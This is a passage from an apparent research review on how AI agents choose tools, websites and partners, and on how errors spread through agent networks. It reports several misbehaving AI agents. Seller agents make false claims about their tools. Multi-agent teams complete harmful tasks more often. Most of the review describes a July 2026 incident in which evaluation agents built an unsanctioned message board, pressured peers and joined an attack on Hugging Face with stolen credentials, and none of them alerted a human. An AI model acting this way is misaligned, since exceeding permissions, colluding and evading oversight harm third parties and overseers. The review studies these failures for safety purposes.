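The order of the tools often had a strong effect on which one a model chose. When two tools for placing orders differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. Qwen picked the first tool even when the parameter lists differed. The 98% figure therefore describes the effect of the text alone, and actual choices between two tools may be very different.

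The model also assumes that β does not depend on what the other tools look like, which was not always true. For email, Gemini's estimated β for a fuller description was 0.55 overall, but it was 3.50 when one of three tools had the fuller description and −1.83 when two did. In both cases, Gemini favoured the tool whose description differed from the other two.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the parameter explanations changed choices least, and scrambling the descriptions changed them much more. This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues, who instead changed the parameters' names and grouping. A ranking of the parts of a listing therefore depends on how drastically the experimenter edits each part.

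### When one tool fits the request better

The email task shows why parameter lists matter. In each row of the table, the models chose between a standard tool, with the fields "to", "subject" and "body", and a changed version. The range covers the five models.

| Change to the second tool | Request | Picks of the changed tool |
|---|---|---|
| "to" becomes "receiver" | Ordinary | 35–51% |
| "to" becomes "recipient_id" | Ordinary | 1–10% |
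| "to" becomes "recipient_id", and both tools explain their fields | Ordinary | 40–50% |
| Optional "cc" field added | Ordinary | 45–63% |
| Optional "cc" field added | Asks for a copy to a second person | 100% |
| "cc" added, and "to" becomes "recipient_id" | Asks for a copy to a second person | 53–100% |

The requests gave an email address, but "recipient_id" sounds like a field for an identification number. Li and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the tool because of this mismatch. Consistent with that explanation, the preference largely disappeared once both tools explained their fields. Avoiding a tool that might reject the input is sensible when the listing doesn't say what the field is for.

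When the request asked for a copy, only the tool with the "cc" field could fulfil it, and all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. With the misleading name in the last row, Gemini and Qwen still always picked the capable tool, but the other three models did so in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise picked a tool that couldn't send the copy.

These choices fall under two of the four grades. They were payoff-responsive when the tools differed in fit, since they changed with what the task required. When the tools were equivalent, the models chose by position or wording, which is a bias. Always choosing the first of two identical tools does not harm the user, but the habit can do harm if it persists when the first tool is worse. Li and colleagues did not run any of the tools and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so agents that reason at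 length or learn from failed calls may choose better.

Agents choose the more suitable tool more reliably when the difference in fit is easy to see. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a choice between a tool that could do the job and one that couldn't. When the unsuitable tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, even if its description was full of praise. But when its only fault was a numerical limit that was too low, praise raised the share of trials in which nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when it had to upload a 300 MB file, picking a praised tool with a 5 MB limit 80% of the time. Wang separated the two kinds of mismatch only after seeing the data, so this contrast needs confirmation.

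Registries can make such limits easier to compare by listing them in separate fields. When the weaker tool was praised, nano picked the capable one in 49% of trials if the limits were stated in prose, and in 88% if the listing showed only fields and no sales text. Without the praise, nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials from prose alone, so the main benefit of the fields-only listing was to counteract the praise.

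### How providers write for agents

Providers can exploit these biases by editing their tools' names and descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools with the same function and edited the description of one. With the most effective edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) raised a tool's share of picks from about 20% to as much as 81% by editing its name and description. In Wang's experiments, ordinary advertising praise with no checkable content also raised a tool's share by about 43 percentage points, and adding a checkable specification helped no more than adding a single superlative.

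Researchers wrote the edits in these experiments, but Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, let AI agents write them. They set up two markets, each with ten real tools advertised as sources of Amazon or Instagram data. Before the markets opened, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 fields, such as price or rating, it returned. These records let them check every claim and purchase.

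Each tool had a seller agent whose only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. The seller saw a sample of its tool's output, every tool's current description, and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. The buyers, the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions.

Sellers in such a market can gain by overstating what their tools do. Suppose only one of three tools returns a product's sales rank, and buyers pick at random among the tools that claim to return it. If all the descriptions are accurate, the capable tool gets every request for a sales rank. If a second tool falsely claims to return it, each of the two gets half of these requests, and if the third does the same, each tool gets a third. Buyers then get their answer only a third of the time, and the sellers making false claims lose nothing as long as buyers don't remember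 bad results.

Tang and colleagues ran the markets with five different models as sellers. All five claimed more and more fields, including some that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, buyers still found capable tools about as often as before. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote final descriptions of Amazon tools that averaged 4.7 claims each that contradicted the sample output it had seen, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the tools sounded alike, and buyers chose by position instead. The table shows how often buyers got an answer.

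| Condition | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 98% | 94% |
| At the start | 89% | 77% |
| After rewriting by Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 30% | 40% |
| Random choice | 28% | 35% |

Buyers in these markets started fresh with each question and saw neither the vendors' names nor usage figures. This isolates the effect of the descriptions, but it also removes the main penalty for a false claim, a bad reputation. False claims may therefore do less harm in markets with reviews or repeat customers.

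The sellers may not have acted strategically. They tried to get their tools picked more often, which depends on how buyers respond, but they may only have imitated descriptions that had sold well, which would be payoff-responsive rather than strategic behavior. An experimenter could test this by telling the sellers, before the first round, that buyers will try each tool before choosing. Strategic sellers would remove their false claims at once, while imitators would wait until other descriptions started to win. A human provider who edits a description because agents respond to praise is clearly acting strategically, whether or not the agents are.

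A strategic buyer would trust a description less if its writer profits from exaggeration. An exploratory part of Wang's research comes close to testing this. In four of five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the tool with more sales language by 26 to 34 percentage points. The models may have considered the provider's incentives, or they may only have learned to avoid the word "sponsored". The second explanation seems more likely, because a general warning that some tools came from commercial partners affected only one of the five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points).

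### Choosing among websites

Agents that search the web choose among data sources as well as tools. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents based on 12 models as they searched the live web for products, places to stay and academic papers. A search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select several. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and they rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

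All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others, and they mostly agreed on which. For example, ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table shows the median rate at which it selected the worse result.

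| Website of the worse result | Website of the better result | Worse result selected |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

A website's results may differ in ways that the listed requirements don't capture, so these figures alone don't show that the website's name mattered. To test whether it did, Song and colleagues kept the titles and text of two results the same and swapped their web addresses and source names. In every domain, every model chose the same result more often under a preferred name. The difference was largest for shopping, where it ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points.

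A preference for a website can still be reasonable if its name is evidence of something the result doesn't show, such as price. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to two products that had no listed price, the preferred shop's share of choices fell in all five models they tested. It fell by 28 percentage points for Tulu-3-8B but only 3 for Qwen3.5-27B, which still picked the preferred shop about 94% of the time, so assumptions about price explain little of Qwen's preference.

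Training can teach a language model to keep relying on a clue that is no longer useful. Researchers invented shop names and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. In one version, a certain shop offered the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, the models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good, up from about 50% before training. This choice was biased because the shop's name had helped predict the reward during training but had no value in the test.

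*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources depend on the subject. When models compared papers with equivalent content, they chose the one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was medicine, but only 19% if it was computer vision. This suggests that the models use a source's name partly as a sign of expertise in the subject, rather than simply favouring famous names.

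Instructions can change some of these choices. In a test with real news stories, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, which had little effect. But when they told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price when choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%. Telling an agent what to look for may therefore work better than telling it what to ignore, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

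These experiments tested only how agents pick from results that a search engine or the experimenter had already supplied. An agent may also have to choose which search engine or database to query. We know much less about how agents make that choice, and their preference for certain websites may not carry over to it.

### Choosing from agent directories

An agent looking for another agent often reads the cards that agents publish under A2A. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each skill on a card can have tags and sample requests, and a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, sends its task to the agent whose card seems to match best. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the cards as metadata explicitly designed to influence this choice.

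A large directory contains too many cards for a model to read. The system in *SSR* (2026) searches the whole directory, ranks the cards and passes at most K of them to the orchestrator, which chooses from this shortlist. If a card is shortlisted for only 30% of suitable tasks, a more persuasive description can't get its agent chosen for more than 30% of them unless it also improves the card's search rank.

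In some systems, every agent has a card, but fixed rules assign the links instead of a model choosing them. *Mind the Boundary* (2026) describes a company system that uses fixed routing rules because they make its behaviour easier to reproduce and debug. The rules also avoid a problem described in *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025), where vague or overlapping descriptions can lead an orchestrator to send a task to the wrong agent.

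There is little evidence on how models choose among agent cards. These works mostly describe how to build or protect directories, and none runs an experiment like those of Li and colleagues, using equivalent agents whose cards differ in one field. Biases towards praise and early positions probably carry over, since the model again chooses from text that providers wrote. But unlike an ordinary tool, an agent can refuse a task or deliberately do it badly, so an orchestrator has more reason to consider the agent's incentives. The earlier test for strategic choice, which changes a partner's incentives but not its description, could show whether orchestrators take those incentives into account.

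## How chosen links affect the spread of errors and harm

An agent that picks an unreliable partner or tool damages its own work first, but the damage grows if other agents build on that work. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways errors spread between connected agents. An agent may treat another's output as a premise, take repetition of a claim as support for it, or store an unchecked claim and reuse it later.

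Links that each distort information only slightly can still do harm when information passes through many of them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a relative loss of roughly 6% per step, which a test of a single link could easily miss.

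### How far an error spreads

Whether an error dies out depends on how many further agents each affected agent passes it to. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derives this for diseases, and the same mathematics applies to an error that gets one chance to cross each link. If an error crosses a link with probability T, and a share pₖ of the agents have k links, a newly affected agent passes it on average to

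R = T × Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / Σ k pₖ

others. The formula uses k − 1 because one of the agent's links is the one the error arrived through. If R is below 1, the error dies out. If R is above 1, it can reach a large part of the network.

Suppose T is 0.25 and links are mutual. In one network, every agent has 4 links. In another, 90% of agents have 2 links and 10% are hubs with 22, so the mean is again 4. The results are

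equal links: R = 0.25 × (4 × 3)/4 = 0.75

with hubs: R = 0.25 × (0.9 × 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 22 × 21)/4 = 3

The hubs make such a difference because errors reach them often and they pass those errors to many other agents. They hold 55% of all link ends, so an error that crosses a random link arrives at a hub 55% of the time. A hub then passes it to an average of 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 other agents, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary agent.

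In the network with equal links, an error affects five agents on average, including the one where it starts. In the network with hubs, Newman's method gives a 35% chance that an error from a random agent spreads widely. The chance is 97% if the error starts at a hub and 28% if it starts elsewhere. An error that spreads widely eventually reaches about 35% of all agents, including nearly all the hubs.

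A small rise in T can also greatly increase spread. With equal links, the average outbreak grows from 5 agents at T = 0.25 to 13 at 0.30 and 133 at 0.33. Above one third, errors can spread widely. With hubs, this threshold is only one twelfth. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reviews the extreme case of networks in which the number of links per node follows a power law with an exponent below 3. The threshold falls towards zero as such a network grows, so even an error that rarely crosses a link can spread widely.

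These figures describe the early stage of an outbreak in a large random network. Later, many of an agent's partners already have the error, so it spreads more slowly. Real networks also contain clusters, where an agent's partners are linked to each other. According to *Properties of highly clustered networks*, clustering lowers the threshold but reduces the total number affected. The formula fits least well when agents adopt a claim only after hearing it from more than one partner. An error may then stall at agents that hear it once and spread more easily inside a cluster, where several partners repeat it.

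### Experiments with assigned topologies

Harm can also spread through a team because no member recognises it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single language-model agent and teams of four specialists handled harmful requests. The teams were connected in a chain, a star or a mesh (a complete network). In the star, a fifth agent, the orchestrator, sent each specialist a narrow instruction. In the mesh, any agent could hand work to any other. The requests came from three benchmarks: BrowserART (100 tasks in a web browser, such as phishing), RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code) and OS-Harm (44 misuses of a desktop computer). The table shows how often GPT-4o agents completed the harmful task.

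| Topology | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No topology was the safest throughout. The OS-Harm figures also rest on very few cases, since 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much of the task each agent saw. In the star, a specialist might see only an instruction to fill in a form, not the request that made it harmful. In the mesh, agents saw the overall goal and could refuse. The chain did worst on malicious code, perhaps because passing work from design to coding, review and testing looks like ordinary engineering. At the planning stage, the chain refused only 8% of these requests, while the single agent refused 84%.

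Two other results complicate this explanation. A star with one specialist completed only 5% of the harmful browser tasks, fewer than the single agent, so a star is not dangerous in itself. When the researchers let all agents in the four-specialist star see a shared record of actions and reasoning, harmful completions rose slightly on BrowserART, to 33%, and rose to 23.8% on RedCode-Gen. A record of individual steps may be a poor substitute for the original request.

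The model mattered as much as the topology. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the malicious code requests in any of these topologies. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% when it worked alone to 37% in the star. For Llama 70B, the star and the mesh were about equally risky.

In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) kept the topology fixed and changed what the links carry. Their latent links replace text with the sender's internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a request. A small network converts these into input for the receiver. The researchers trained this network on harmless mathematics problems and left the language models unchanged. The table shows how far the teams complied with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 100 and averaged over four benchmarks.

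| Topology | Text links | Latent links |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

The latent links seem to suppress the start of a refusal. In the team of two, the receiver began its answer with a refusal with probability 0.84 when the link used text and 0.29 when it was latent. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with "Sorry", compliance fell from 31.1 to 1.6. They also showed that an attacker who retrained just one link between an expert and the summariser could raise that team's score to 80.3. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models with stronger safety training may behave differently.

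In both studies, the researchers assigned the topologies, so the results do not show the effects of agents' own choices. Mesh agents could choose whom to delegate to, but no comparison team was assigned the same delegations. The studies do show that selecting links by performance alone is dangerous. On BrowserART, the four-specialist star completed more ordinary tasks than the mesh (97.6% against 81.0%) but also far more harmful ones. Latent links cut token use by 30% to 53% and improved accuracy in five of six comparisons. An algorithm that rewards accuracy and penalises token use, like those described earlier for language-model teams, would therefore often select the less safe option.

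### Why chosen links might raise the risk

One can argue that free choice of links makes widespread errors more likely:

1. An agent that adds a link gets the benefit but bears only part of the added risk, because the link also exposes its other partners.
2. Agents that choose their links tend to pick the same popular partners, which creates hubs.
3. Hubs make errors spread further.
4. So letting agents choose their links raises the risk that errors spread widely.

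Blume, Easley and colleagues, in *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, support the first premise with a model. Each agent fails on its own with probability q, and a failure crosses each link with probability p. An agent with d links and a total probability φ of failing has the expected payoff

π = a·d·(1 − φ) − b·φ

so it earns a for each link if it survives and loses b if it fails. New links need both sides' consent, and any agent can leave by cutting all its links.

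In an example with four agents, a = 1, b = 10, q = 0.1 and p = 0.5. An agent without links has an expected payoff of −10 × 0.1 = −1. An agent in a pair fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.145, so its expected payoff is 0.855 − 1.45 = −0.595, which is 0.405 higher than with no links. The table shows the gains over having no links as the agents add one link at a time.

| Links | Gains of A, B, C, D | Total | Next change |
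|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, A–B and C–D | 0.405 each | 1.62 | B and C link |
| Chain A–B–C–D | 0.082, 0.516, 0.516, 0.082 | 1.20 | A and D link |
| Ring | 0.231 each | 0.92 | A and C link |
| Ring with one diagonal | 0.505, 0.000, 0.505, 0.000 | 1.01 | B and D link |
| Complete | 0.291 each | 1.16 | None |

Each new link benefits both agents who form it, and no agent would rather leave the final network. Yet all four agents end up worse off than they were in the two pairs. When B and C link, they gain 0.111 each, but A and D lose 0.323 each.

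Blume and colleagues prove a much stronger result for very large networks in which p and q are small. The best network, judged by its worst-off member, gives each agent about 1/p links. Failures begin to spread widely at about this number. Stable networks have slightly more links, and this small excess is enough to destroy almost all the benefit the worst-off agent could have had.

The result depends on what links are for. In *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (2019), an agent benefits from the number of others it can reach, directly or indirectly, so a second route to the same agents is useful only if an attack might cut the first. Under this assumption, the networks that agents form stay sparse, and contagion does not significantly lower total welfare while they are sparse. An agent that wants several independent reviews of its work gains from each direct link,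 as in the model of Blume and colleagues, while one that only needs a path for its messages is closer to the 2019 model. We need to know how AI agents use their links before we can assume that they will form too many.

For the second premise, Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems may come to prefer each other to humans as partners, either because other AI systems are available, fast, cheap or compatible, or out of bias. This could give some systems a more central role than anyone intended. The experiments described earlier support the premise only in part, because some language models favoured popular partners but others spread their contacts widely.

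Designers also create hubs, for instance when they assign a star network. Whether letting agents choose their links raises the risk therefore depends on the alternative. It might lower the risk compared with an assigned star.

The third premise holds for mutual links, but needs qualifying if information flows one way. Suppose every agent reads 4 others, and T is again 0.25. Suppose also that 10% of the agents are hubs with 22 readers each, and the rest have 2 readers each. An error that crosses a random link reaches a hub only 10% of the time, because hubs read no more sources than other agents do. The agent it reaches therefore has 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 2 = 4 readers on average, so R is 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as if every agent had 4 readers. Hubs raise R only if they also read more sources than other agents do. An error that starts at a hub is still dangerous, even if the hub reads few sources,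 because the hub passes it directly to 0.25 × 22 = 5.5 readers on average. This fits Zhang and Krishnamurthy's accuracy tests, in which errors from central agents reached more of the network than errors from peripheral ones.

A model that many agents share can also act as a hub, even though it is outside the network of messages. Hammond and colleagues point out that many agents may run on the same few underlying models. Two agents with no link between them can then make the same mistake at the same time, however carefully each chooses its partners.

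The argument therefore gives good reasons to expect trouble in some networks, but it doesn't establish its general conclusion. A direct test would plant an error in networks where agents chose their own links, then compare its spread with the spread in networks where the same agents were assigned the same number of links. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

### Dropping bad partners and watching hubs

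Agents that choose their partners can drop unreliable ones, which agents with assigned links can't do. The reinforcement-learning agents described earlier learned to favour cooperators when they could see past conduct. In the network with hubs, however, R falls below 1 only if T falls below one twelfth, so the agents would have to stop two thirds of the errors that now get through. Dropping a partner after discovering its error doesn't stop that error if it has already been passed on, so it protects more against partners that err repeatedly than against a single bad message.

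The speed of spread matters especially for deliberate attacks. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image made agents pass harmful instructions to each other. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for instance, it would pass a million after 20 steps.

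Agents may also misjudge which partners are unreliable. In a simulation from *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), agents occasionally replaced a dissimilar partner with a more similar one. Compared with random replacement, this produced tighter clusters of opinion and made agents' beliefs about credibility more like those of their partners. An agent that judges partners by how often they agree with it may therefore drop a partner that could have corrected its errors.

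Agents with good judgement may all choose the same reliable source, and then they are all wrong whenever it is. Suppose 100 agents each read a different source, and each source is independently wrong 5% of the time. On average, 5 agents are wrong, and a majority is almost never wrong. If all of them switch to a single source that is wrong only 1% of the time, the average falls to 1, but in 1% of cases all 100 are wrong. The switch is an improvement if each agent's error does separate damage, but a group that relies on a majority vote to catch errors is worse off.

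The other objection is that hubs are easier to watch than hundreds of scattered links. In the network with mutual links, suppose an operator checks everything the hubs pass on and catches 80% of the errors. A hub then passes an error to 1.05 others instead of 5.25, and R falls to

0.55 × 1.05 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.69

The same check on a random 10% of agents would lower R only to 2.76. Concentration therefore makes a network more vulnerable when there are no checks, but much easier to protect. Hammond and colleagues likewise propose focusing monitoring on the most critical agents and connections and making the most important systems more secure.

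This works only if someone can see the hubs and has the authority to check them. When agents belong to different companies, there may be no such person. An operator also can't monitor links it doesn't know about, such as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used during an evaluation in July 2026. And if checks slow a hub down, agents that favour fast replies, like the shopping agents described earlier, may move to an unchecked partner, so the operator would have to keep looking for new hubs.

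### Fees, caps and the right to refuse

Monitoring limits the damage that links do, while other remedies change which links agents form. The four-agent example shows how they differ.

A fee makes agents take account of the exposure they impose on others. B and C each gain 0.111 from their link, so any fee above 0.111 per side stops them from forming it, but the fee must stay below 0.405 or the original pairs would also break up. A fee of 0.323 per side would exactly match the harm to A and D. But this harm depends on the link's position in the network, which the agents' operators may not know. A flat fee is the same for a link within a closed group as for one that joins two groups, although the second usually exposes more agents. Fees can also discourage useful links, as in the connections model, where a link cost of 0.6 left four agents with no network.

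A cap is easier to enforce because it requires only counting links. A limit of one link per agent keeps the four agents in their two pairs. But a cap that is too loose can be worse than none. With a limit of two, the agents can follow the steps in the table as far as the ring and get stuck there with a total of 0.92, less than the 1.16 they would reach without a cap. The model of Blume and colleagues includes a cap somewhat above 1/p, and its stable networks still lose most of their value.

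Caps on links are more effective against hubs. If every agent in the larger network could have at most 4 links and the agents replaced the ones they lost, the network with hubs would become the network with equal links, and R would fall from 3 to 0.75. But a cap restricts a reliable database that thousands of agents should be reading just as it restricts a careless hub. An operator can also easily evade a cap by running several copies of an agent, each with its own allowance, unless the cap applies to the copies together.

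An agent that can refuse links can protect itself from a bad partner, but not from the other links its partner forms. In the four-agent example, both sides agree to every link, yet A loses most of its gain when B links to C because A has no say in that link. A could threaten to leave B. If B believed the threat, it would turn C down, since without A it would be at the end of a three-agent chain and get only 0.182, compared with 0.405 in the pair with A. But A gets 0.082 by staying and 0 by leaving, so B has little reason to believe the threat. A binding agreement that neither takes other partners would solve the problem for both.

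Refusal works better when whole groups use it. Blume and colleagues compare a market in which agents deal only within closed groups with an anonymous one, in which agents choose how many partners to have but not which ones. Failures that start in one closed group stay there, so groups slightly larger than 1/p can give every member a payoff above a/p, which anonymous linking can't do. But correct information stays inside the group too, and an error may reach most members quickly because clustering gives it many routes to the same agents.

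Retraining can make a given latent link safer, which none of these remedies does. Huzaifa and colleagues retrained links that attackers had compromised, with rewards for refusing harmful requests and for solving harmless tasks. Harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8 on average, lower than with the original links. Compared with before the attacks, average accuracy was about the same on one mathematics benchmark and about 3 percentage points lower on a set of hard science questions.

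## Links that agents made without permission

Fees and caps do little if agents can build links of their own. An agent makes an unauthorised link when it contacts a reviewer its operator has ruled out or builds a connection its operator never granted. An agent that picks a poor reviewer from its list has not done this, because it is still choosing within its option set. An unauthorised link lets the agent do more than it is permitted to do. A directory that offers new partners during a task also widens an agent's choice, but with the operator's permission.

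### Unauthorised links, coordination and collusion

An agent can make an unauthorised link without cooperating with another agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left notes or files in outside systems, usually to aid their own memory. If no other agent reads them, the agent has only made an unauthorised link to a data source.

Coordination means that agents arrange who does what, or when. OpenAI trains some agents to divide a shared task among themselves through a collaboration tool. These agents coordinate over permitted links, for the purpose the developer intended.

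collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* says that agents collude when they cooperate to gain an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend. Collusion can occur over permitted links and without any arrangement. Imagine two agents that check each other's work over a link their operator set up. Each starts to overlook the other's mistakes because it expects the same leniency in return, but neither ever proposes this. If coordination included every kind of mutual adjustment, all collusion would involve it. The narrower meaning is easier to apply to logs, where messages that assign work are visible and a tacit understanding is not.

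### The July 2026 message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

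The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. It didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, so agents came up with the idea of a board at least twice. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents seem to have used the board mainly when they were stuck. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Part of the difference may arise because agents that can't solve their task run longer and have more time to find a board.

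The investigators used text patterns to sort about 70,000 messages, not counting files. About 53% of these gave answers, ideas or other information, 27% were questions or requests, and 5% coordinated work.

They also had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. Ninety-seven joined to get information about the program that scored their tests, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 to get shared infrastructure or login credentials. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity. The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI scored the tests, and OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve their scores.

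collusion.wiki reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki and shared answers to a web research task. The Tom's Hardware article *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that OpenAI later disclosed more unsanctioned message boards and file sharing between agents.

### How the agents divided the work

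About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer introduced itself to the founder. It had the same task but a much larger budget, and the founder shared its notes. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even the lower figure would make the newcomer a hub, a position no designer had given it.

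The agents also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent found that a teammate's file had disappeared and announced a countdown before replacing it, and the teammate thanked it after returning. Another agent proposed a riskier step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and used them to sign a total of 429 messages. The signatures let readers check who sent a message, but not whether the sender had authority to give orders.

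### Helping agents with other tasks

The agents had many different tasks, but those with impossible tasks shared an aim, because a general way to get a passing score would help them all. One agent reasoned that investigating a peer's problem would not benefit its own task, but might free the peer to find something useful to everyone. Another asked itself whether a peer's success would improve its own score, then decided that helping would be altruistic and that it had budget to spare. A third thought it might be unfair to withhold a discovery from agents with their own deadlines, but considered the board risky because its task didn't tell it to help others.

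Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments would probably end the run of any agent that carried them out, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They sometimes pressured agents, for example by telling one that it had already lost its chance of a passing score. One agent promised to take part, tried to delay, and then apparently agreed after a peer argued that the result would "save hundreds". Another still had a very large budget but concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that a sacrifice was rational.

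The agent that had invented one of these experiments, by contrast, cancelled its part shortly before submitting its own answer, after estimating that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of more than 20%. This suggests that at least some agents weighed the group's needs against the harm to their own task.

### Who declined

Clear refusals were rare. One agent recognised a peer's activity as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another continued to use stolen credentials but refrained from changing or deleting machines that Hugging Face was running. A third, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that had made the proposal complied.

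Of 533 agents on the board before the attack began, over 90% took part. The others may have refused, stayed with other work, or stopped running. Many that joined knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should continue.

The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One agent decided that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, and none of them looked for one. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, an unauthorised link to hundreds of other agents. They knew of no permitted link to a person who could have stopped the attack.

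### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions with them in advance and could redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest.

The investigators' counts are more reliable than their account of the agents' motives. Their analysis traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, which suggests that their records were nearly complete. But they had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were analysing. In The Indian Express'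 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls their analysis "very credulous". The help may therefore have been less generous, and the coordination less impressive, than the report suggests.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

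### Reciprocity or self-interest

Agents mostly posted their discoveries for everyone, including agents that had given nothing. They may still have helped because they expected help in return, which would make their choice strategic. The board had the right conditions for this, since agents used fairly stable names, met repeatedly over several days and could see who had contributed. OpenAI says that agents offered expertise in exchange for help. Wijk and colleagues also found explicit trades, such as an offer to run a protective process for a peer that did the same, but these made up a very small minority of the activity.

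Another explanation is that each agent pursued its own task and found the messages useful. This fits the concentration on unsolved tasks and the widespread interest in the scoring program. It also explains much of the apparent generosity, because an agent working on a general solution was also helping itself. But an agent pursuing its own task should have been tempted to leave the general work to others. The investigators noticed no such free-riding, although agents did prefer work that would also help their own task.

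Third, the agents may have learned a habit of helping other agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from multi-agent training, in which they are supposed to cooperate. It became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Such a habit would be a biased choice under the four grades, however cooperative it looks.

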